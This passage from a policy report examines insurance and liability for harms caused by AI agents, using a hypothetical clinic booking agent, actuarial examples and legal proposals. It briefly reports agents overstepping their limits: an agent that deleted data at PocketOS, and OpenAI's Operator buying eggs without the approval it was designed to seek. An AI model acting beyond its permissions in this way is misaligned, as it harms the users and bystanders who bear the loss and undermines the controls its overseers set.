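Not all of these policies would help an outsider. Munich Re's cover depends on average performance. If the clinic's agent is allowed to lose one booking in 200 and loses one in 250, the policy pays nothing, even though one of the lost bookings was the driver's. AXA XL's addition is only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a clinic that buys a vendor's agent cannot use it. Testudo's policy comes closest to what the driver needs, since it covers a third party's financial losses from negligent errors arising from AI output. The clinic could buy this policy, but its vendor could not, because Testudo does not yet insure companies that sell AI products.

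Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs and cover the remaining risk with its own money. It had raised $10 million by October 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That is a fifth of the highest limit in the table, so Harbor would need backing from a larger insurer to cover many big claims.

None of these companies seems to publish prices. Trout and colleagues call the existing products expensive, scarce and often narrow. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for cover that explicitly includes generative AI. For a clinic with a $5,000 premium, a 10 per cent increase is $500 a year, which may be less than the risk costs to insure. Some buyers may also not pay what they said they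 would.

Insurance limits are low even for leading AI companies. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

### Why the risk is hard to insure

An insurer sets its price by estimating how often losses will happen and how large they will be. For AI, it has few past claims, and they vary enormously in size. CSIS compares Air Canada's C$812 with Anthropic's $1.5 billion and concludes that an insurer can only guess at the average loss. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a clinic's booking agent will not cause a copyright dispute over training data. But even an insurer that covers only booking agents would know little about how often they fail. Li, an actuary, adds that reconstructing what an agent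 did and why is often difficult, which makes past incidents less useful for pricing.

Past claims also go out of date quickly. Insurers usually sell cover for a year at a time, and agents become much more capable within a year. The policyholder may also give its agent new permissions or switch models during that time. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test agents directly and repeatedly instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

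Without such tests, insurers face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose 100 careful clinics each expect $2,000 a year in claims and 100 careless ones each expect $10,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge at least the average, $6,000. The careful clinics would pay perhaps $3,000, so they don't buy. The insurer is left with the careless clinics, loses $4,000 a year on each and has to raise its price to $10,000. The careful clinics remain uninsured, and a patient harmed by one of their rare mistakes can collect only from the clinic.

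Correlated loss, where many businesses suffer losses at once, is harder to fix. Insurance normally works because losses at different businesses are independent, so an insurer with many customers can predict its total losses for the year. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a $100,000 loss. The expected total is $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $2 million less than once in 500 years. If all the losses come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs $100 million in reserve to pay every claim, and the clinics pay for that reserve through higher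 premiums.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Providers run several models that fail in different ways, and many vendors keep a second provider's model ready in case the first goes down. A spare model helps during an outage, but it cannot restore a booking the first model has already deleted. Other causes can hit many policyholders at once. Three cloud companies supply about 60 per cent of the computing that agents run on, and a single court ruling that widened liability would raise claims against every firm that uses an agent.

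The Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for how much the insurer can find out about the customer, and had difficulty with five more. Several companies still insure AI, but these results help to explain their low coverage limits.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model for now, because no single policyholder can control them. This would protect insurers from the $100 million year but withdraw cover from victims just when a fault had harmed the most people. It would also create disputes over causes. The driver loses her booking either way, but the insurer might pay if the vendor's settings were at fault and refuse if the provider's model was. Without good logs, nobody may be able to tell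 which caused the loss.

### What a sublimit leaves unpaid

Some insurers cover AI losses but apply a sublimit, a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss. CSIS describes cyber and errors and omissions (E&O) policies whose AI sublimits are a small fraction of the overall limit.

In a hypothetical case, a software company has a $5 million E&O policy with a $500,000 sublimit for AI. Its agent corrupts a pharmacy chain's records, and a court awards the chain $2 million. The insurer pays $500,000, and the software company pays $300,000, which is all it has. The chain receives $800,000 and bears the remaining $1.2 million.

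| AI cover in the $5 million policy | Insurer pays | Software company pays | Pharmacies bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, and the insurer accepts the claim | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| $500,000 sublimit | $500,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| AI excluded | $0 | $300,000 | $1.7 million |

The table leaves out the deductible and legal costs. Many E&O and cyber policies subtract defense costs from the limit. If the insurer spends $200,000 on lawyers, only $300,000 of the sublimit is left for the pharmacies, and their loss rises to $1.4 million.

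The pharmacies might have seen a certificate showing that the software company had $5 million of insurance. Business customers often ask for one before they sign a contract, but it may not list a sublimit. A customer who wants to rely on a supplier's insurance therefore needs to ask how much it pays for AI losses, which the pharmacies' patients would have no opportunity to do.

The example also suggests why insurance affects more than compensation. The software company loses everything it has under either the sublimit or the exclusion, and nothing under the silent policy. (Whether insured firms become more careful or less is the subject of the next section.)

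### Claims and disputes so far

Courts have given little guidance on the new exclusions. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet showed how courts and insurers would interpret them. She expects the first disputes to concern E&O policies and policies for company directors. In December, Lyons still described disputes over cover as yet to come.

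Payments are even harder to trace than disputes. Insurers rarely announce what they pay on individual claims, and under silent cover they may record an AI agent's mistake as an ordinary professional error. Chubb tells customers in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or a privacy breach. An insurer could therefore have paid for dozens of AI agents' mistakes without being able to count them.

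Lawsuits involving generative AI rose 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. But patent, copyright and privacy claims were among the largest groups, so the total is weak evidence about agents that delete records or send wrong orders.

When such cases do reach court, the wording of the exclusions may influence how victims present them. Under an exclusion like Berkley's, a claimant who says that AI caused her loss gives the insurer, which may be the only party able to pay her, a reason to refuse. Her lawyer would do better to allege that the clinic's managers failed to check the appointment book, which may be equally true. The insurer could still refuse by proving that the clinic used an agent, probably from the clinic's own records.

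## Does insurance make firms more careful?

If an insurer pays for every booking the clinic loses, patients can count on compensation, but the clinic has less reason to stop losing bookings. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. The American judge Frank Easterbrook, quoted in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, wrote that "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional risks". But insurers lose money when customers have accidents, so they have reason to find out which customers are careless and charge them more. Scholars disagree about which effect is usually stronger.

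### The clinic chain buys insurance

Suppose the courts make the chain of clinics pay for all of the $5 million of harm its booking agent could cause. Without insurance, the chain spends $230,000 a year on safeguards, which is the best amount for society.

If the chain buys a policy that covers the whole loss for a premium that stays the same whatever precautions it takes, safeguards no longer save it any money. It therefore spends nothing on them, and expected harm rises to $1 million a year. If the premium instead always equals the expected harm, a safeguard that cuts expected harm by a dollar also cuts the premium by a dollar. The chain then spends $230,000 on safeguards again and pays a premium of $100,000.

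| Insurance | Spending on safeguards | Yearly risk of an accident | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $230,000 | 2% | $100,000 |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | 20% | $1 million |
| Flat premium, but the chain pays the first $1 million of any loss | $69,000 | 10% | $500,000 |
| Full cover, premium falls by half of any reduction in expected harm | $161,000 | 4% | $200,000 |
| Full cover, premium tracks safeguards exactly | $230,000 | 2% | $100,000 |

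The result therefore depends on what the insurer can observe. Past claims don't help much, because serious failures are rare. Even a chain with a 10 per cent yearly risk of a serious failure has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without one, compared with 90 per cent for a chain with a 2 per cent risk. The insurer has to examine the safeguards, and some are easier to check than others. If it can confirm that backups exist but not that anyone has tried to restore data from them, the chain will pay for the backups and skip the tests.

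Insurance can even make a judgment-proof firm more careful. A company with the same risk but only $500,000 in assets spends nothing on safeguards when uninsured. With full cover and a premium that exactly reflects its risk, it would spend $230,000. But it would not choose to buy that cover, because the safeguards and premium would together cost $330,000 a year, while its expected loss without insurance is only $100,000.

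### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. The condensed version published by the Cato Institute gives two commercial reasons for insurers to try to reduce accidents. An insurer that finds a cheap safeguard can require it, charge lower premiums and win customers. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also keeps the savings from any accident it helps to prevent.

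The clinic chain illustrates the first reason. An insurer that cannot check safeguards has to charge the chain at least $1 million for full cover. A rival that can verify that the chain has spent $230,000 on safeguards could offer the same cover for slightly more than $100,000. The chain's total cost, including the safeguards, would fall by about two-thirds, so it would probably choose the rival.

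Insurers can influence their customers by inspecting sites, giving discounts for precautions, advising on safer methods and paying for research. They can also refuse a claim if the customer lied on the application. Ben-Shahar and Logue think discounts have an advantage over government rules, which usually require the same precaution of everyone, because a discount lets each customer decide whether the precaution is worth its cost.

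Discounts can also encourage precautions that protect other people. Lojack is a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves are warier where many cars have one, so it also protects owners who never bought it, but the buyer isn't paid for protecting them. An insurer that covers many of those cars gains from the reduced risk of theft, and insurers often take 20 per cent off the premium for drivers who fit the device.

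The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers reduce harm this much. Trout reports their argument that a deductible simply leaves part of the loss uninsured. In the table, making the chain pay the first $1 million halves the expected harm compared with full cover at a flat premium, but leaves it five times as high as before the chain bought insurance.

Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition can discourage insurers from making customers safer. If one insurer pays for engineers to improve a clinic's agent, a rival can offer the safer clinic a cheaper policy the next year. Insurers may also set premiums too low to win customers.

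Insurers can also save money by reducing what their customers owe without reducing the harm those customers cause. One study Trout cites found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued. An insurer might advise a clinic to keep fewer records of what its agent does. The clinic would lose just as many bookings, but the driver would find it harder to prove what happened to hers.

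### Trout's two-step test

To predict whether insurance will reduce harm, Trout first looks for reasons firms would be too careless without it. Firms may have too few assets to pay for the harm, be overconfident, face pressure from competitors or expect the government to rescue them. If no such problem exists, firms already take the right amount of care, and insurance can only make them less careful.

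The second step is to judge whether insurers can and will correct the problem. Insurers work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, also tend to do better, because members share the savings from fewer accidents and can put pressure on careless members. Clear liability rules help too, since they make it harder to save money through legal manoeuvres.

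Trout expects insurance to do more good when the harm falls on outsiders rather than customers. Outsiders can't punish a careless firm by taking their business elsewhere, so there is more carelessness for insurers to correct.

He also expects insurance to help more with catastrophic risks than with routine ones. Managers tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and they often change jobs before a rare accident happens. Insurers cannot ignore rare events so easily. European rules, for instance, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer can learn about small risks by selling cheap policies and waiting for claims, but one catastrophic claim could ruin it, so it has to study catastrophic risks before covering them.

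Research on pollution insurance broadly fits this prediction. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance for frequent, minor pollution at best made firms slightly more careful, and sometimes made them more careless. Insurance for rare, serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

Most errors by business agents are more like the minor pollution. The grocer is an outsider, which counts in favour of insurance, but his loss is small and common. An insurer that collects $5,000 a year from the clinic is unlikely to spend $2,000 of that testing the booking agent, and is more likely to send a questionnaire.

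Testing the vendor's agent would be better value, because one test could prevent errors at every clinic that uses it. But the vendor's insurer gains from testing only if the vendor would otherwise have to pay for those errors, and the vendor's contracts usually cap what it owes. The grocer probably has no claim against the vendor or the clinic, so neither company's insurer would save anything by protecting him.

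### Four precedents

Anaesthesia may be the most encouraging case. In the mid-1980s, American malpractice insurers began letting anaesthetists study settled claims to find out what had gone wrong. Trout and colleagues report that this work, the Closed Claims Project, led to better practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. *To Err Is Human* (1999), an Institute of Medicine report, put the death rate at 2 per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s and about 1 per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. That is a fall of more than 97 per cent, although the two estimates may not have counted deaths in the same way.

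Insurers deserve only part of the credit. They supplied the files, but doctors analysed them and wrote the new standards. Devices that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood also became common in these years, and might have spread without the project.

Car insurers have acted more directly. According to Trout, insurers with about 80 per cent of the market fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. They also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Cars have become much safer, but governments also tightened rules and improved roads over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

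Stronger evidence comes from a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once the monitoring started. But Trout also cites research that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Both findings fit the clinic chain example, in which insurance reduces care unless the premium depends on how careful the chain is.

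American nuclear insurers inspect each power plant and add a surcharge if they find problems. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the leading official estimate was once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums normally include a margin for uncertainty, so that figure may reflect caution more than good information.

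Nuclear operators already had liability insurance in 1979, but good pricing did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island that year. Afterwards the industry set up an inspection body and a mutual insurer. The insurer required operators to join the inspection body and later used the inspection findings to set premiums. This combination is widely regarded as a success, but insurance was only one of several pressures for safety. A federal regulator could also close unsafe plants, and operators feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them.

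Cyber insurance has been more disappointing. Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff (2025), whose work Trout discusses, found that insurers struggle to measure how well a particular company protects itself, and base premiums largely on easily checked facts such as the company's size and industry. Some insurers have also made matters worse by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach secret, which protects the policyholder in court but prevents other companies from learning from the mistake.

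Cyber insurers have made money. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premium income that year. Trout reasonably takes this as a sign that they priced the overall risk well. But it does not show that their customers became safer, because an insurer can charge 1,000 companies the right total without knowing which are careless. Insurers have had some influence through conditions of cover, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, but such a requirement does not make a company safer if it would have added the measure anyway.

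### Audits, tests and monitoring for agents

The risk from AI agents resembles cyber risk more than nuclear risk, because thousands of different businesses use agents and the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues want insurers to avoid the problems of cyber insurance by examining the agents themselves.

One way insurers could make firms more careful is to have their AI agents audited against a published standard. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers an agent's security, safety and reliability, among other things. An insurer could use the audit report to set the premium, or refuse to cover agents that fail. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also argues that tying premiums to standards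 and certification would give developers a financial reason to make AI safer.

Audits can turn into box-ticking, especially if they mostly check documents. A clinic's agent could confuse patients with the same surname even though the clinic has an excellent written policy on cancellations.

Performance tests measure the agent's behaviour directly. Trout and colleagues suggest using the scores to set premiums, since there are few past claims to base them on. If an agent loses one booking in 200, a test with 10,000 simulated bookings should produce about 50 errors within hours, while a single clinic might need years to produce as many. But the test cannot show how much each error would cost, and its results apply only to the kinds of booking it includes. A vendor that knows the test can also tune its agent to pass it.

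Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers eventually work with model providers to monitor how policyholders use AI and whether their controls are working. Monitoring would catch a firm that passes its audit and then gives its agent wider permissions. The experience with monitored drivers is encouraging, but those drivers volunteered. Careless firms may refuse monitoring, and careful ones may not want an insurer to hold records that a claimant's lawyer could later demand.

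Several of the people who recommend these tools work for companies that would profit from them. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance for agents and publishes AIUC-1, though he says the company did not fund his article. His co-authors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include employees of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon. Three of the seven authors of *Insuring emerging risks from AI* work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research company. Their knowledge of the business is useful, but none of these works shows that the proposed tools have reduced harm from agents.

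### Pricing from the agent's own records

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose basing premiums on an agent's trace, the step-by-step record of what it did. They argue that an insurer cannot set a premium based on the AI model alone, because the same command may be harmless in a test system and ruinous at a bank.

Their method uses fixed rules that a customer or insurer can inspect. A program sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, sending a message or deleting. It then scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. A fully reversible action scores zero overall, whatever its other scores. The program combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions, and uses the result to estimate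 the chance and size of a loss for that customer.

The expected insurance claim is then

p·v·(1 − r)·E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the chance of a loss, v is how clearly the trace links it to the agent, r is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the most the insurer will pay. E means the average over possible losses. Suppose a task has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, with v = 0.8, r = 0.1, a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit. The insurer would pay on $50,000 of the loss, so the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $360.

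Xu and colleagues compared two ways of pricing insurance on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for everyone who used the same product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task, and pricing from traces reduced that error to $569. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Such mispricing leads to adverse selection because overcharged customers leave.

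More accurate premiums did not prevent any losses in the simulation, because customers could not respond by becoming more careful. Losses fell only when the system also stepped in during the task, for example by sending a risky action to a person for approval. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of tasks by 72 per cent. It required reviewing 18.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 51.3 per cent for a panel of AI reviewers that reduced losses equally well.

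These results are less impressive than they look. The traces in the second test were real, but the researchers assigned the customers and the losses. The rules that set the prices also generated the "true" losses, so the small pricing error mostly shows that the method can reproduce its own assumptions. An expert review left 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but does not confirm the dollar amounts. In a separate check on 5,000 coding traces, the risk score ranked a bad run above a good one only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Xu and colleagues say their results should guide the choice between policies, not serve as actual insurance rates.

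They also limit the method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, because an insurer needs comparable past tasks. That would include a booking agent but exclude a general-purpose assistant with access to everything.

The most promising part is the check before an action runs. It might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which was drastic and hard to undo, whereas a higher premium the following year would have come too late. But the method sends an action for review only if the expected saving in insurance claims exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, each mistake costs the driver $1,000 and the grocer $4,000, and a human check costs $2. The check prevents an average of $5 of harm per deletion, so it is worth making. But if only the driver can claim, the check saves the insurer an average of $1, which is less than the $2 it costs, so the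 deletion goes ahead without review.

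## Which reforms would make firms take more care?

The insurer in the last example skips a worthwhile check because the grocer has no claim. Courts and legislators could give him one, help victims trace harm to the right firm, or make sure that firms can pay what they owe. Each reform raises a different part of s, the share of the harm that a firm expects to pay, and most proposals raise only one part.

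### Should victims have to prove carelessness?

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University and a consultant to the insurer Relm, would make firms pay for the harm their AI causes whether or not they were careless. Negligence depends on what a careful firm would have foreseen, and Lior told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that it is hard to foresee how AI will go wrong. Programmers, data trainers, distributors and users all influence what an AI system does, so a court may be unable to tell whose mistake caused the harm. Lior compares AI to a tiger, whose owner has to pay if it gets out and bites someone, whatever precautions the owner took. She expects the law to return to negligence once companies have found safety measures for AI comparable to seat belts and airbags in cars.

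Strict liability would solve only some of the problems she describes, because victims would still have to prove which company's system harmed them. The man with the phone, for example, would still have to find out whose agent was calling him.

Strict liability also does not always give firms the stronger incentive to take care. At s = 0.4, the clinic chain would spend $139,000 on safeguards under strict liability but the full $230,000 under negligence, if courts can tell what full care is. The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on how well courts can judge the care a firm takes with an agent.

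Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that there are currently no clear standards for developing and deploying AI, so courts have no baseline for reasonable care. This supports Lior's case for strict liability now and negligence later.

Herbosch has more confidence in existing law. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how different AI is from earlier products. He proposes compensating victims for a lost chance, and also suggests that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Developers would then be strictly liable for it, which puts him closer to Lior than his defence of existing law suggests. They disagree mainly about whether courts can handle the remaining cases without a new rule.

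Douglas cites a July 2026 study of 559 American federal court opinions involving AI, which found that the courts had mostly applied existing doctrines. But a study of court opinions leaves out people who never sued because they expected to lose.

As a compromise, Haykel proposes that courts presume the developer liable if a victim shows that the harm resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had followed the applicable standards or, where none exist, had kept reasonable safeguards in place. This would cost careful developers less than strict liability, since they could still win. But victims would need evidence of how the agent was built or run, which few patients could get.

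Haykel also worries about rules on shared blame. In 33 American states, a claimant who is mostly to blame recovers nothing, so a developer sued by a user may try to blame the user for the instructions or passwords they gave the agent. Bystanders rarely face this problem, because they usually did nothing a developer could blame for the harm.

### Injuries and lost money

*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, March 2026) supports strict liability for physical injuries only. Companies that make or deploy AI would pay for every injury arising from its use if three conditions hold. First, of the parties that would respond to liability, the company must be the one that can reduce the risk most cheaply. Second, consumers must have little reason to avoid risky products. Logue thinks this is usually true, because people misjudge risks and their health and disability insurers charge the same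 premium whatever AI products they use. Third, the remaining accidents must be independent of one another, so that the company can insure against them and include the cost in its price.

Logue would replace lawsuits over these injuries with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Officials would award benefits from a fixed schedule, and injured people would give up their claims under state law.

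He rejects this approach for AI that gives financial or legal advice. Investors often lose money because the whole market falls, which advisers can't prevent and insurers can't easily cover. He prefers a heightened duty of care and duties of loyalty for these systems, with strict liability only when they fail to carry out a task correctly.

A lost booking fits neither category well, because the clinic's driver lost only money but no market fell. She could have phoned to confirm, but she didn't know she needed to. The clinic or its vendor could add a date-of-birth check for every patient at once. Most lost bookings are also independent of one another, except when a shared model fails. Logue's three conditions therefore seem to support strict liability for many financial losses too, though he doesn't go that far himself. Courts or legislators would first have to relax the economic loss rule.

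The strongest argument against strict liability is that it raises costs for the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If companies must also insure the same injuries, they raise their prices to recover the cost, and their customers pay for cover twice.

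Suppose an agent's errors cause an average of $10 a year in medical bills per patient. Health insurers pay these bills, and nobody can prove negligence. Strict liability cuts the bills to $8. The clinic's insurer charges $12 per patient to cover that $8, because liability claims involve lawyers and investigations, and the clinic raises its prices by $12. Patients get $8 back on average, for bills that their health insurers have already paid. They spend a net $4 on duplicate insurance to save $2 in medical bills. With these figures, strict liability benefits patients only if it cuts the harm by more than a third.

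Logue and Geistfeld both start from the fact that victims have their own insurance. Logue concludes that consumers won't demand safer products, so companies need a stronger incentive to make them, while Geistfeld concludes that this incentive may cost more than it is worth. Who is right about a particular product depends on how much safer liability makes it and how much it costs to insure the same injury twice. The duplication is smaller where a health insurer can reclaim its payment from the victim's damages, as American insurers often can, though two insurers then have to handle one injury.

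Geistfeld's objection hardly applies to the driver or the grocer, because few people have insurance against a lost booking or a missed delivery. The objection is weakest for losses like these, which are the kind that most business agents cause and that Logue's proposal leaves out.

### Making sure that firms can pay

A stronger claim is worth little against a vendor with no money. Legislators could require vendors to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell compared the two requirements in 2005. A firm with enough assets to pay for all the harm it could cause takes proper care, because it would bear the full loss. But an asset requirement shuts out poorer firms, including some whose services are worth more than the harm they do. Compulsory insurance lets those firms operate, and they take proper care if the insurer can observe their precautions and adjust the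 premium to match. If it can't, they may take less care than they would without insurance.

In an invented example, a vendor has $1 million in assets and the same risks as the clinic chain, including a possible $5 million loss to others. Its services are worth $600,000 a year before the cost of safeguards and accidents, and every victim sues and wins.

| Requirement | What the vendor does | Net benefit to everyone per year |
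|---|---|---|
| None | Spends $69,000 on safeguards | $31,000 |
| $5 million in assets | Closes, because it has only $1 million | $0 |
| Full insurance, premium tracks safeguards | Spends $230,000 on safeguards and $100,000 on the premium | $270,000 |
| Full insurance, flat premium | Closes, because the premium would be at least $1 million | $0 |

If the vendor's services were worth $2 million a year, it would stay open and pay the flat premium. Its victims could then collect in full, but the vendor would spend nothing on safeguards, whereas it would spend $69,000 without insurance.

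The best evidence on compulsory insurance comes from the oil industry. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas producers insure against damage beyond their own assets. Small producers could previously escape large bills through bankruptcy, so the law should have affected them most. Large producers serve as a comparison because they could already pay for their damage.

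The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, compares violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after June 2001, when the law passed. Violations by small producers fell noticeably, but those by large producers did not change meaningfully, so a general trend in the industry probably does not explain the improvement.

The improvement came partly because many small producers cut output and those with the worst environmental records closed. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive production, which may have cost society more than it was worth, stopped altogether.

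The Texas insurers could base premiums on each producer's safety record, but few AI agent vendors have a long record, and nobody systematically counts the bookings their agents lose. A similar law for vendors might therefore produce something closer to the flat premium in the table.

Trout argues that compulsory insurance for AI should be "narrow, deep and restrictive" rather than "broad, shallow and permissive". His mandate would require a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a specialist mutual. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive leaves the risk with the company, so no outside insurer gains a reason to check the company's safeguards.

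Neither version of the mandate would make a clinic much more careful. The narrow one would not cover the clinic, and under the broad one the clinic's premium would still be too small to pay for testing its agent. A mandate for agent vendors would probably be more useful, but only if vendors were liable to the patients of the clinics they supply.

Even for the clinic chain, the gap in ability to pay is the smallest. Closing it completely would cut the total yearly cost from $569,000 to $492,000. Changing the law to allow every claim that victims now make unsuccessfully would cut it to $389,000.

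### Immunity in exchange for audits

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for precautions that others can check. Haykel describes two from 2025. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to audit and certify AI developers. Certified developers would have a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors made when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their AI. In return, developers would have to publish details of how their systems work and fail. The professionals would remain responsible to their clients.

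Immunity lowers s, so the audit has to replace the incentive that liability provided. If the auditor makes the clinic chain spend $230,000 on safeguards, patients are as safe as they would be if the chain paid for all the harm. If the auditor accepts $69,000, the chain has no legal reason to spend more, and a patient harmed by the agent can't recover damages.

Haykel doubts that audits are ready for this role. The certifying organisations would need developers' business, so they might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could revoke an organisation's authority but might lack the expertise to know when to do so. Haykel also cites OpenAI's Operator, an agent that was designed to ask before buying anything but in February 2025 spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without asking. If a leading developer's own checks can miss such a failure, an outside auditor's certificate is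 weak grounds for immunity.

A narrower immunity might avoid some of these problems. Haykel suggests that a certified developer could have its damages capped, or could be immune only from claims by people who chose to use its agent. Under the second option, the clinic could not sue the vendor, but the driver, the grocer and the man with the phone would keep any claims they had. This option seems much fairer to third parties, but vendors might not want it because their contracts already limit what customers can recover.

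Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a 2025 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, outlines a more radical exchange. AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, and companies that took part would be immune from negligence and similar claims. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the vendor and the clinic would have little reason to offer much to a grocer who has no part in the negotiation. Ball would allow lawmakers to set minimum terms, and the grocer would have to rely on those.

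### Funds that pay without a lawsuit

A no-fault fund compensates people for a certain kind of harm without deciding who was to blame. Haykel's examples include the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The claimant has to show only that the harm occurred and is of a kind the fund covers. If lost earnings were covered, the driver could be paid without hiring a lawyer. The grocer would benefit only if the fund also covered knock-on losses, which would be much harder to predict and limit.

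Such a fund can compensate victims well without making firms any more careful. Suppose 100 clinic chains pay for it in equal shares. A chain that prevents $100 of harm saves itself only $1, so s is 0.01 and the chain spends nothing on safeguards. Contributions could depend on each chain's past claims, but serious failures are too rare for past claims to show much about how careful a chain is. If joining were voluntary, the safest firms would stay out to avoid paying for the others.

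Haykel's more promising model is the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever caused the spill. A fund for agent errors could collect 1,000 small claims against the same vendor and sue once, even though none of the victims would have sued alone. The vendor would then face claims for more of the harm its agents cause, which would make it more careful. However, the fund could recover only what the vendor legally owes.

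Haykel suggests starting with a pilot in a limited area, such as unauthorised payments above a minimum amount by financial agents. The minimum would keep administrative costs down but exclude many of the small losses that courts already fail to compensate.

### Where governments stand

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he said that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" and that they could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This position may not be final, since in July the administration was considering an independent regulator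 to vet AI models (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*).

In October, Eastland reported that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But relying on existing law leaves s unchanged. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable.

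Several proposals in Congress would change that law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Harm from defective AI systems | Bill, 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deploying firms | Foreseeable harm they failed to take care to prevent | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by AI agents | Bill, autumn 2026 |
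| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by their AI, even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |

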